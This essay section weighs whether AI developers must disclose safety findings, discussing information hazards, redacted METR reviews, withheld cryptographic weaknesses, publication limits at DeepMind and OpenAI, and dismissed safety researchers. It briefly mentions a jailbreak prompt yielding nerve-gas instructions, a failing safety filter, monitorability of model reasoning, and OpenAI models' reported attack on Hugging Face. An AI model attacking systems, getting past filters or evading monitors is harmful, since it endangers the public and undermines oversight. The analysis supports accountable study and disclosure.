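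The criticism about appearances applies even more strongly to AI developers. Facebook never claimed to be its users' fiduciary the way OpenAI claimed to be humanity's. A legislator who believed the claim might see less need for disclosure laws. Defenders of the quasi-fiduciary argument should therefore use it as a reason for scrutiny. Balkin's proposal is also narrower than the quasi-fiduciary argument. It covers only people whose data a company holds, and most people a dangerous model might harm have no dealings with the developer.

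Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent come closer to the Charter's language in their book *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). They argue that a state holds its authority in trust for its own people and, in some respects, for humanity. International law lets each state govern a territory and exclude outsiders, and in return the state must respect everyone's human rights. They use this reasoning to explain, for example, why a government may not send refugees back to persecution.

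A state has the kind of authority that Miller requires of a fiduciary, since it makes binding rules and other states recognise its right to do so. AI developers have no such authority. Under a broader test from Fox-Decent, which Miller quotes, fiduciary duties arise when someone "unilaterally assumes discretionary power of an administrative nature" over important interests that are especially vulnerable to it. The word "unilaterally" helps the quasi-fiduciary argument because it removes the need for consent, but the argument has trouble showing that a developer's power is "administrative". A developer that releases a model after deciding how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable makes a choice that people normally expect a public authority to make, but so does the owner of a chemical plant who decides how much poison to store near a town. Governments regulate the owner and his neighbours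 can sue him, but people don't consider him their trustee.

Treating developers like states would also lead to less publication than one might expect. Governments owe their citizens an account of what they do, but they keep many secrets, and government scientists often need permission to publish.

### Whether the argument needs a mission

If power alone created a duty of candour, every leading developer would have that duty. Google and Meta can endanger as many people as OpenAI or Anthropic can, and a failed safeguard does the same damage whoever built it. Many people would welcome this conclusion, and it is a good argument for disclosure laws that apply to everyone. But it would make the missions irrelevant, and it would extend the term "fiduciary" to anyone strong enough to hurt others, a usage Miller rejects.

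A mission could matter because it changes what people are entitled to expect. Someone buying a house knows that the seller is acting in his own interest, so she hires her own surveyor. If the seller tells her that he is acting for her, he can no longer excuse his silence about a rotten staircase by saying that she should have protected herself. A developer that says it acts for humanity gives up the same excuse. This argument resembles the reliance argument, but it does not require proof that anyone changed their plans, because a fiduciary must be loyal even to a beneficiary who never knew of the undertaking.

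On this account, a company's power makes its duty to humanity important and its mission strengthens that duty, which binds some companies more than others. OpenAI made the clearest commitment, using the word "fiduciary" in its Charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is similar, but it made no comparable claim about its duties in its certificate of incorporation. Google DeepMind's public mission statement would also count to some extent. A defender of the argument could exclude Google by relying only on governing documents, but that would also exclude OpenAI's Charter.

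### The failing filter

In the safeguard case, only the company knows that its filter often fails, and the people who would suffer from the failure cannot find out. If the company has made an undertaking like OpenAI's, then under the quasi-fiduciary argument it has a moral duty to tell them. Privately notifying business customers would not be enough if the filter is meant to block requests that could endanger the general public.

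Repairing the filter within the week would not end the duty. A trustee who loses the beneficiary's money and quietly replaces it must still account for what happened, because the beneficiary is entitled to judge how well she is managing the trust. In the same way, the company should report that it released a model with a weak filter even if the danger has passed, which an ordinary duty to warn would not require.

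The company could meet its duty by publishing the failure rate, the type of filter and the method of testing in its next safety report, without releasing the researcher's paper. She could still object to how it decided, because managers who own shares or are responsible for the product's sales had a personal stake in refusing. Managers at OpenAI could refer the paper to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and those at Anthropic could ask the trustees for an opinion.

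## When the mission itself is a reason to withhold

Suppose a researcher finds a short prompt that makes a popular model give working instructions for producing nerve gas. Her company's mission is to benefit humanity, but nobody would say this obliges it to publish the prompt. Defenders of corporate secrecy can generalize from such cases. They can accept that the company has bound itself to serve humanity and still argue that it sometimes does this best by staying quiet.

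This reply counts against all three arguments. A promise to share research has an unspoken exception for research that would get people killed, and OpenAI warned in its Charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Recruits who relied on a company's openness could not reasonably have expected it to publish instructions for an attack. The reply is strongest against the quasi-fiduciary argument, because a company that owes candour to everyone cannot inform the people at risk without also informing their potential attackers.

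The reply is clearly right about the nerve gas. Most findings are less dangerous than that, and managers who cite danger may be worried about something else.

### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011) named such dangers in *Information Hazards*. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

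Some information is dangerous because of its details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, which Bostrom calls a data hazard. With an idea hazard, the general idea is dangerous by itself because a competent enemy can work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to dangerous information that was already public. In Bostrom's example, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept warning how easy they were to make.

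The paper in the safeguard case poses little risk of any of these kinds. It leaves out the wording that gets past the filter, so an attacker would not learn how to bypass it. He would learn that it is worth trying, but the company has already disclosed the filter in its own safety report, and he can test it himself.

Bostrom's category of information hazards is very broad. *Information Hazards*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, lists spoilers and embarrassment among his types. A company that calls a finding an information hazard has therefore said only that releasing it might harm somebody. The company still has to say who, and to weigh that harm against the harm of withholding the finding, such as customers continuing to trust a filter that doesn't work.

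### Where safety findings overlap with capabilities

The same list includes development hazards, which come from progress in a field. Anthropic has cited this kind of worry as its reason for generally not publishing research that makes AI more capable. This policy is hard to apply because safety research and capabilities research often overlap.

Sometimes the same method makes models both better behaved and more profitable. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want. People compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. The method also made chatbots helpful enough to sell, so publishing it gave other developers both benefits.

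Evidence about risk can also contain information about how to build models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes what Anthropic removed from the public version, including details of how it filtered its training data and how its models differed across generations.

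Anthropic also withheld an estimate of the increase in effective compute used to train Opus 4. Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR used the estimate to judge whether Opus 4 might be dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and therefore more dangerous. A competitor could have used it to work out how quickly Anthropic was improving.

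Tests for dangerous abilities raise the problem most directly. If researchers ask a model to break a cipher and it succeeds, they learn about the model's risks, but they also have a way to break the cipher.

### Danger, commercial value and embarrassment

Companies also refuse papers that contain errors or customers' data, but authors can usually fix those faults. The harder disputes arise when a company withholds a paper to prevent harm to people outside it, to keep commercially valuable information from rivals, or to protect its reputation.

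A mission to benefit humanity supports withholding a dangerous finding, provided that publishing it would probably do more harm than silence.

A public-benefit mission only partially supports withholding commercially valuable information. A company needs income to pursue its mission, so it can reasonably keep back a training method that took years to develop. But managers can also describe embarrassment as commercial harm, because bad news drives customers away. The difference is in how the company would lose money. If a rival would copy the method, the information has commercial value. If customers would leave because they learned something true about the product, the company is trying to stop them from making an informed choice. Publishing the failure rate in the safeguard case would cost the company money mainly in the second way.

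A company can also argue that its commercial secrets are dangerous because it is more careful than its rivals, so anything that helps them catch up makes everyone less safe. This could be true of one developer, but every developer can claim it, and a company is a poor judge of its own carefulness. The argument also covers only information that would make rivals' models more capable. A finding that a common type of filter fails would mostly help rivals make their models safer, which a company with this worry should welcome.

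The mission does not justify withholding a finding to avoid embarrassment. Managers who sincerely fear that the public will misunderstand a result and overreact can publish an explanation with it. Whether a finding is withheld for the mission or to avoid embarrassment may also matter legally for OpenAI's directors, who must consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

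The clearest recent case of secrecy based on danger is a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI posted on December 5, 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of their discoveries.

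The companies' conduct suggests that they meant what they said about danger. They restricted access to the findings even among colleagues, though managers who fear bad publicity seldom mind if a colleague knows. They also decided to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. And they had little to be embarrassed about, because the discovery shows how capable their models are.

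Anthropic had published a less dangerous discovery in July 2026. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. Publishing these attacks while withholding a result that somebody might exploit is consistent with a policy based on danger.

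The decision to keep the timelines secret is harder to assess. The timelines might show rivals or hostile governments how powerful a model the work requires. But without them, outsiders can't check whether the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly". If the dates would reveal too much, the companies could state how many days passed between each discovery and the report to the government.

In the statement, the companies endorse the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If that is right, secrecy only gives defenders time to replace the old systems, and the reason for it weakens as they do. The companies gave no date or condition for releasing the methods. They could have committed to reconsider once the most important networks had switched.

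Confidential disclosure allowed some outside checking. The Record reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US government, had confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

### METR's redacted evidence

A month earlier, METR had published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because people will have less time to notice and correct problems if each generation of models helps build the next one faster. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

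METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential material that might help its competitors move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

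Anthropic's reason concerns both danger and commercial value. Three weeks earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic had explained that it could not share everything relevant to its safety work because some of it might help malicious actors and some was "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". It then showed METR data that included training and compute metrics. By Anthropic's own description, therefore, some of what METR saw was commercial information of the kind any company keeps secret.

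Anthropic let METR publish the alarming conclusion, so fear of embarrassment does not explain most of the redactions well. The mission may also support withholding the details. If AI research is already accelerating, publishing details that would help other developers accelerate could be dangerous. But Anthropic was using the same knowledge to speed up its own work, so this argument also requires that Anthropic be a safer developer than the ones publication would help. METR's conclusions about the pace of research do not establish that.

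Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if they were necessary to get the report. That is a sensible attitude towards a company that owes the public nothing. But if the company has a duty to share its safety findings, it should justify each redaction by the harm it prevents, and should not treat the rest of the report as a favour.

An earlier omission is harder to defend. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

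That sentence would not help anyone to train a model or attack a computer. Readers would have learned from it how unsure Anthropic was about a claim it had made to them. Anthropic may have left it out to keep the public version simple, but that reason involves neither danger nor a trade secret. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

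Anthropic has also let reviewers publish criticism when it could have stopped them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company had the right to veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions. They concluded, among other things, that examples missing from the public report made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

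### Google DeepMind's rules and OpenAI's economists

Commercial reasons were more explicit at Google DeepMind. In April 2025, after speaking to seven current and former research scientists, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that the laboratory had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Under the new rules, it held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Former staff said the laboratory was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made its Gemini model look bad beside others.

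Google DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research, and that the updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the newspaper that some work could not win approval for strategic or competitive reasons, and that the changes would spare researchers from spending time on it.

A six-month delay in publishing a new training technique has a plainly commercial motive, and a fairly mild one. Reluctance to publish results that make Gemini look bad is about avoiding embarrassment. One current employee said the company had blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT, because publishing it might look like a hostile act. The person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security vulnerabilities,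 and said it gives the developers concerned a chance to fix a flaw first. Both people are unnamed, so outsiders cannot tell whose account of those papers is right.

Whether OpenAI pulled back from publishing economic research is disputed. Such research could harm the company's reputation with legislators and the public, but publishing it poses little danger. An estimate of how many jobs AI might replace would not help an attacker, and rivals could do little with it.

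OpenAI's Jason Kwon argued in his internal memo that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but should build solutions as well as publish research on the problems, because it was putting AI into the world and not only studying it. This is a good reason for OpenAI to do more than publish, and might justify a short delay while it prepares a response. It does not justify silence, because governments and other employers also need time to prepare for job losses. A spokesman told WIRED that the team does rigorous analysis that helps the public understand AI's effects, including possible disruptions, and that OpenAI had expanded its work since hiring a chief economist.

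### Who decides, and how much to hold back

A finding too dangerous to publish in full seldom has to stay completely secret. Software security researchers have long relied on delaying publication. Google's team normally gives a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw, then publishes details even if the maker has done nothing. Without a deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret by never repairing it. An AI developer could set a similar deadline for publishing a weakness in a filter. Some flaws in AI models have no known repair, so the developer might sometimes need an extension, which it should have to justify.

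Redaction suits a finding whose danger lies in a few details. In 2025, METR judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria that other reviewers could use:

- their scope, meaning how much the company removed and what kind of information it was;
- whether the company's stated reasons were good ones;
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and society's interest in transparency;
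- whether the missing material affected any of the reviewers' disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions small and reasonable on balance. Anthropic had marked where each one was, so readers knew the rest of the text was complete. When METR recommended summarising some of the missing information about the models' capabilities, Anthropic added to the public report a description of what it had shared.

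These methods also help to show when a claim of danger is a pretext. If managers say a paper is dangerous because of one paragraph, the author can offer to delete that paragraph. If they still refuse to publish, they need another reason. Similarly, a danger that comes from an unrepaired flaw should end once the flaw is repaired, so managers who still withhold the paper may be trying to avoid embarrassment, which may last for years.

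Confidential disclosure to an evaluator or a government is the most restrictive option that still lets somebody outside the company check the evidence. Its weakness for AI is that the experts who see the evidence have no agreed way to interpret it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues that the science of how humans might lose control of AI is too immature for auditors simply to verify companies' claims. She notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. An accountant can examine a company's books in private because accounting has settled rules about what counts as profit. AI evaluators still have to develop such rules, and they will do it better if other scientists can see the evidence and disagree.

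The managers who would have to answer for bad news should not be the only judges of whether publishing it is dangerous. An outside reviewer could check their judgment without having the power to release the paper. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. If reviewers always had this right, they could announce that a company had no good reason to withhold a finding, without revealing the finding itself. The arrangement still depends on the company, which chooses the reviewers and decides what to show them. METR is therefore in a stronger position when it can say, as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does, that four companies took part and that they redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from the exceptions it noted.

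### What published papers can show

The best available count of what companies publish comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities. The researchers took papers from OpenAlex, a public research database, and from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They used an OpenAI model to help identify papers on safety and reliability, and found 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities, 1,178 in total. For most comparisons, they credited each institution according to its share of a paper's authors.

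The companies do not seem to neglect safety in general, since safety and reliability accounted for 16% of their papers, against 12% of the universities'. But they published little about what happens once people use the models. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as misinformation, persuasion, and medical or financial uses, compared with 6% at the universities. The companies produced 8 papers on misinformation, while the universities produced 53. Only four papers in the whole database addressed moderating or filtering content, the subject of the paper in the safeguard case.

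Strauss and colleagues think that commercial incentives help explain these gaps, because companies may be reluctant to study or publicise problems with their own products. That is plausible, but the universities' share was only slightly higher, and academics lack the data that companies collect from users. The study also left out system cards, where companies often report unwelcome test results, and its searches for high-risk subjects looked only for certain words in titles and abstracts. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. This fits the Financial Times' account, though DeepMind was also shifting from pure research to products then.

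A count of published papers cannot show how many the companies suppressed. If a company published nothing on addictive chatbots, its managers might have rejected ten papers, or nobody there might have studied the subject. Failing to study it could be worse for the public, but would not involve suppressing a finding.

Companies do sometimes publish findings against their own interest. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic released the results of safety tests on each other's models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 model better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models. A year later, OpenAI admitted in a report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' attack on Hugging Face, according to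 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Anthropic's admission is stronger evidence of candour than OpenAI's report, which followed a widely known attack. No public scandal had forced Anthropic to compare its models with a rival's. Both cases show that companies sometimes publish embarrassing findings, but not how often embarrassment stops them.

In the United States, drug companies have to register their trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they want to use the results to get a drug approved, so researchers can later look for unpublished trials. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues did this for 74 trials of antidepressants. The companies had published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 were unpublished and 11 had been published in a form that made them look positive.

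AI developers could register their safety studies with an outside body before they know the results, and report each year which ones they had published. They could keep entries sealed for a time if the titles would reveal their plans. A register would miss unplanned discoveries, including some of the most important. But if a company published nearly all its reassuring results and few of its worrying ones, outsiders could see the pattern without reading the dangerous papers.

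## From a company's duty to share to a researcher's freedom to publish

Even if a company owes the public its safety findings, that duty does not by itself free its researchers to publish them. A company that owes a supplier $10,000 must pay it, but its bookkeeper still may not send the money without approval, however overdue the bill is. Similarly, a researcher who has measured a failing filter may hold a finding that the company must release and still need her managers' approval to publish it.

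### Claims, liberties and powers

In 1913 Wesley Hohfeld, an American law professor, pointed out that lawyers used the word "right" to mean several different things and drew bad conclusions by switching between meanings. A person has a claim when someone else owes her a duty, as a lender has a claim to repayment. She has a liberty to do something when she has no duty not to do it. She has a power when she can change somebody's duties, as the lender can by forgiving the debt.

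If a company has a duty to share safety findings, the people owed that duty have a claim that the company disclose them. Under the quasi-fiduciary argument, the duty is owed to everyone, so a researcher at the company has the same claim as a stranger in another country. That claim does not free her to disclose the findings herself, because she has separately agreed to keep the company's unpublished results confidential. The company can release her from that agreement, and it uses prepublication review to decide when to do so.

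A freedom to publish would change a researcher's position in three ways. She would no longer have a duty to the company to keep her safety findings secret, the company would lose most of its power to refuse permission, and she would have a claim not to be punished for publishing. The protection from punishment matters because employers in California can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason, so a researcher with a liberty to publish but no job protection might be fired the first time she used it.

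The company can meet its duty to the public without giving her any of this. It can publish the failure rate itself, or let outside assessors test the filter and publish what they find.

A defender of the general argument might object that a company cannot make a researcher keep quiet about findings the company itself has a duty to share, and the law partly supports this. Courts generally refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement that would hide a crime, and California's SB 53 contains a similar exception for AI. Under SB 53, a developer may not stop employees who work on critical safety risks from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, and may not retaliate when they do. But this protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority over the problem, not papers published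 online.

The objection also assumes that the company has already broken its duty to share. In the safeguard case, managers who refuse to let the researcher publish her paper may still disclose the failure rate in a later report. A defender who infers the researcher's freedom to publish from the company's duty must also explain why the researcher, in particular, should be able to decide.

### Reviewers with a stake in the answer

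One possible reason to let researchers publish, rather than only require the company to share, is that nobody should trust a company to judge findings about its own failures, because its managers have a personal stake in refusing an embarrassing paper. If the public can learn of a finding only through the company's report, those managers can soften it there.

This is a good reason to take the decision away from those managers, but it does not show that the researcher should have it. She has an interest in publishing because a striking result helps her career, and she may overrate a finding that took her a year. She may also not know that a detail in her paper, harmless on its own, would help an attacker who combined it with one in a colleague's paper.

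In 2016, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a more general problem, which they named the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 researchers know of a dangerous finding and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If any of them may publish alone, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Colleagues who talk to each other do not judge independently, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

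The same arithmetic is a reason not to give every reviewer a veto. If five managers must all approve a harmless paper, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they will block it about 41% of the time. Former Google DeepMind staff complained of having to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Such a rule would stop many good papers even if no manager cared about the company's image.

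The curse is a serious worry for findings that could help someone cause harm. It hardly applies to the paper in the safeguard case, which leaves out the wording that defeats the filter. A defender could therefore narrow the premise to say that researchers should decide whether to publish findings that plainly endanger nobody. But someone has to determine which findings those are. If the managers are too conflicted to do it and the author is too close to her own work, the natural choice is a third person.

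### Recruits and professionals

If the company promised its recruits openness, the researcher has a claim of her own, which the other arguments do not establish. A court would probably not enforce that claim over her signed contract, given the difficulties with promissory estoppel, but the company would still have a moral obligation to her.

The reply is that such a promise would cover researchers unevenly. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2016 might be free to publish a result that her co-author, hired in 2026, must keep secret. The company could also end the freedom for new work by giving notice. A general culture of openness gives only limited support to a claim that researchers are free to publish. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes laboratories that valued openness from the start and whose policies still let researchers argue about AI freely on social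 media. A researcher who has seen colleagues criticise company strategy online can reasonably expect to be allowed to give her opinions, but she can't infer that she may post the company's unpublished test results.

Professional duty is a more promising basis because it does not depend on what the employer said. An engineer who learns that a bridge is unsafe has a duty to the people who drive over it, whatever the terms of her contract. AI researchers have no licensing body, but many belong to the Association for Computing Machinery. Under its code of ethics, members should report signs of risks that might cause harm and may have to blow the whistle if leaders do nothing, though misguided reporting can itself do harm. They should disclose confidential information that is evidence of wrongdoing only to "appropriate authorities". The US National Society of Professional Engineers has a similar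 rule for engineers whose employers overrule them on a matter of life or property.

Courts have been cautious about such codes. Grace Pierce, a doctor at Ortho Pharmaceutical, objected to working on a children's medicine that contained saccharin. She resigned after the company demoted her. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), New Jersey's supreme court accepted that a professional code can sometimes limit an employer's right to dismiss employees, but ruled against her because the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the research. An AI researcher would have a weaker code to rely on.

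The duty is strongest when particular people depend on the professional. In 1996 Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist in Toronto, came to believe that a drug she was testing for the manufacturer Apotex was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disputed this, ended the trials and threatened to sue if she disclosed the risk. She told her patients anyway, and an inquiry commissioned by the Canadian Association of University Teachers later vindicated her. Most AI researchers have no such relationship with the people at risk from a weak filter, who may never have heard of them.

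Richard De George, a philosopher of business, proposed conditions for going outside a company, and they fit the safeguard case better. He thought an employee may do so if a product threatens the public with serious harm, she has told her superior, and she has tried every internal channel up to the board. She is obliged to do so only if she also has evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm. The researcher has the evidence, since colleagues checked her numbers, but she has not yet gone to the board. If she did and the directors ignored her, she might be permitted under De George's conditions to warn the public while the filter was still failing. Once engineers had repaired it, she would need a reason to publish other than warning the public.

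### A mission addressed to staff

The remaining premise, that the mission itself authorises staff to act on it, is the one most closely tied to public-benefit companies. Staff may come to believe this because these companies recruit them by telling them that the work is for humanity. On this view, a manager who suppresses a finding for the sake of sales is departing from the company's purpose, so a researcher who publishes it is doing her job.

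Under American agency law, an employee has authority to act for her employer when she reasonably believes, from what the employer has told her, that it wants her to. A mission statement is part of what it has told her. If a researcher had no instructions about a minor result, she might reasonably think that the mission favoured sharing it. But after her managers have refused, she can't reasonably believe that the company wants her to publish, even if they have misjudged the mission.

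The company can add that it needs one accountable procedure. If two teams measured the filter differently and each published its own figure, customers would not know which to believe. Someone also has to protect customers' data and warn the businesses that depend on the filter, preferably before attackers read the findings. A named official should also have to answer if an attorney general asks why the public heard nothing for six months.

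This is the best reply to all four premises, but it commits the company to more than it may want. A procedure is accountable only if someone outside it can find out what was decided and why. If managers can reject papers without giving written reasons, the company's single procedure is not accountable.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute was about confidential information and dealings with outside organisations, not about a paper that OpenAI had refused to let them publish.

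A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni posted an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three of OpenAI's safety and mission bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They appeal to the mission throughout, writing that it has been central to their lives, that "OpenAI is not a normal company", and that safety staff see risks before anyone else does. They conclude that the freedom to work closely with outside experts, without fear, is itself a safety mechanism.

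Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. He says that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was writing its internal policies as it went along, and that he made every effort to follow them. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that developers can still follow a model's written reasoning. He says that he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

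Wang says she had access to an executive's inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about designs that are harder to monitor to the news site The Information. They also write that OpenAI never raised with them a rumoured allegation about a board-level memo.

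OpenAI disagrees. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that a thorough investigation found the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not specify what each researcher had done. Korbak said the company told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, without giving further details. Balesni said he believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

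Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may be withholding specifics for good reasons, such as the researchers' privacy or the sensitivity of the material, and the researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct well. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the policies were clear. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct, while OpenAI describes the same policy as protecting employees who raise issues about AI safety. The two rules are compatible, because an employee can raise a concern without giving an outsider confidential documents. But Korbak's job was to talk to an outsider, METR, and OpenAI had authorised him to disclose some things to it. Whether he breached OpenAI's trust depends on how far that authority went.

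The researchers say they acted within the norms of the time, and they ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. They do not claim that the mission entitled them to ignore the company's rules. Since the company insists on a single procedure, it can hardly object in principle to being asked to improve it.

The case still matters for publishing because researchers who are unsure what will get them dismissed are likely to be careful about what they write as well as what they say. Korbak et al. write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is weak evidence, because Korbak et al. had already left and have a motive to believe it, but the claim is plausible. A researcher who fears for her job may never submit the paper, so the company never has to explain a refusal.

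### Miles Brundage's departure

Miles Brundage's resignation from OpenAI in October 2024 is closer to the safeguard case because it involved limits on publishing. Brundage had worked there for more than six years, most recently as senior adviser on readiness for AGI. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that he complained of increasingly tight limits on what he could say in published research.

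In his farewell post, Brundage wrote that some publishing constraints are reasonable in industry and that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but that for him the constraints had "become too much". He was objecting to the degree of constraint. He knew the rules well and had little reason to exaggerate, since he also encouraged people to keep joining the company. But he did not identify any paper that OpenAI had blocked, so outsiders cannot judge whether its reviewers were protecting secrets or the company's reputation.

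He gave another reason for leaving, unrelated to review. According to Meyer, he thought people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from the industry. If he is right, even complete freedom to publish would not give company researchers the credibility that outsiders have. This concern made him hesitate over OpenAI's offer of funding, computing credits and early access to models, which he thought might compromise his independence. OpenAI's spokesperson praised his plan for independent research and said the company was excited to learn from it.

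Meyer also recalls that Sam Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner was a director, not an employee, and did not need OpenAI's approval to publish, but freedom to publish does not prevent a chief executive from being angry about what someone publishes.

### The protest at Google DeepMind

In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Google DeepMind staff had protested against a non-disparagement clause in their contracts that applies even after they leave. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of employees joined a discussion group about the clause, which many had been required to sign to get the job. One of them said the public deserves to know about potential harms and often learns of them only when staff speak.

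Google told the newspaper that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that the company has begun leaving the clause out of new contracts but has not changed the old ones. An employee replied that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

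Google's answer did not satisfy them because, in Hohfeld's terms, a company that does not plan to enforce a duty has not released anyone from it. The employee still owes the duty, and the company keeps the power to enforce it if its plans change. Google could have released existing staff with a short letter. It may have had an administrative reason for starting with new contracts, but a former researcher deciding whether to criticise Google would have good reason to want the letter.

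Many DeepMind staff work in London, and UK law already voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as reporting a danger to health or safety to a regulator. The law protects disclosures to the press only under stricter conditions.

Dropping the clause would let staff criticise Google but not publish safety findings, because their separate duty of confidentiality would remain. A former employee could say that she thought Gemini's safeguards were poor, for example, but not reveal the unpublished test that led her to think so. The protesters also work for a subsidiary of an ordinary corporation, and their complaint does not depend on a mission in its governing documents.

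### Assessors in the researcher's place

OpenAI has been developing a way for safety findings to reach the public that gives its own researchers no new freedom to publish. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, posted on November 16, 2026, announced pilots with four outside organisations whose staff will examine OpenAI's models and safety work from inside the company. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies model behaviour; and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings.

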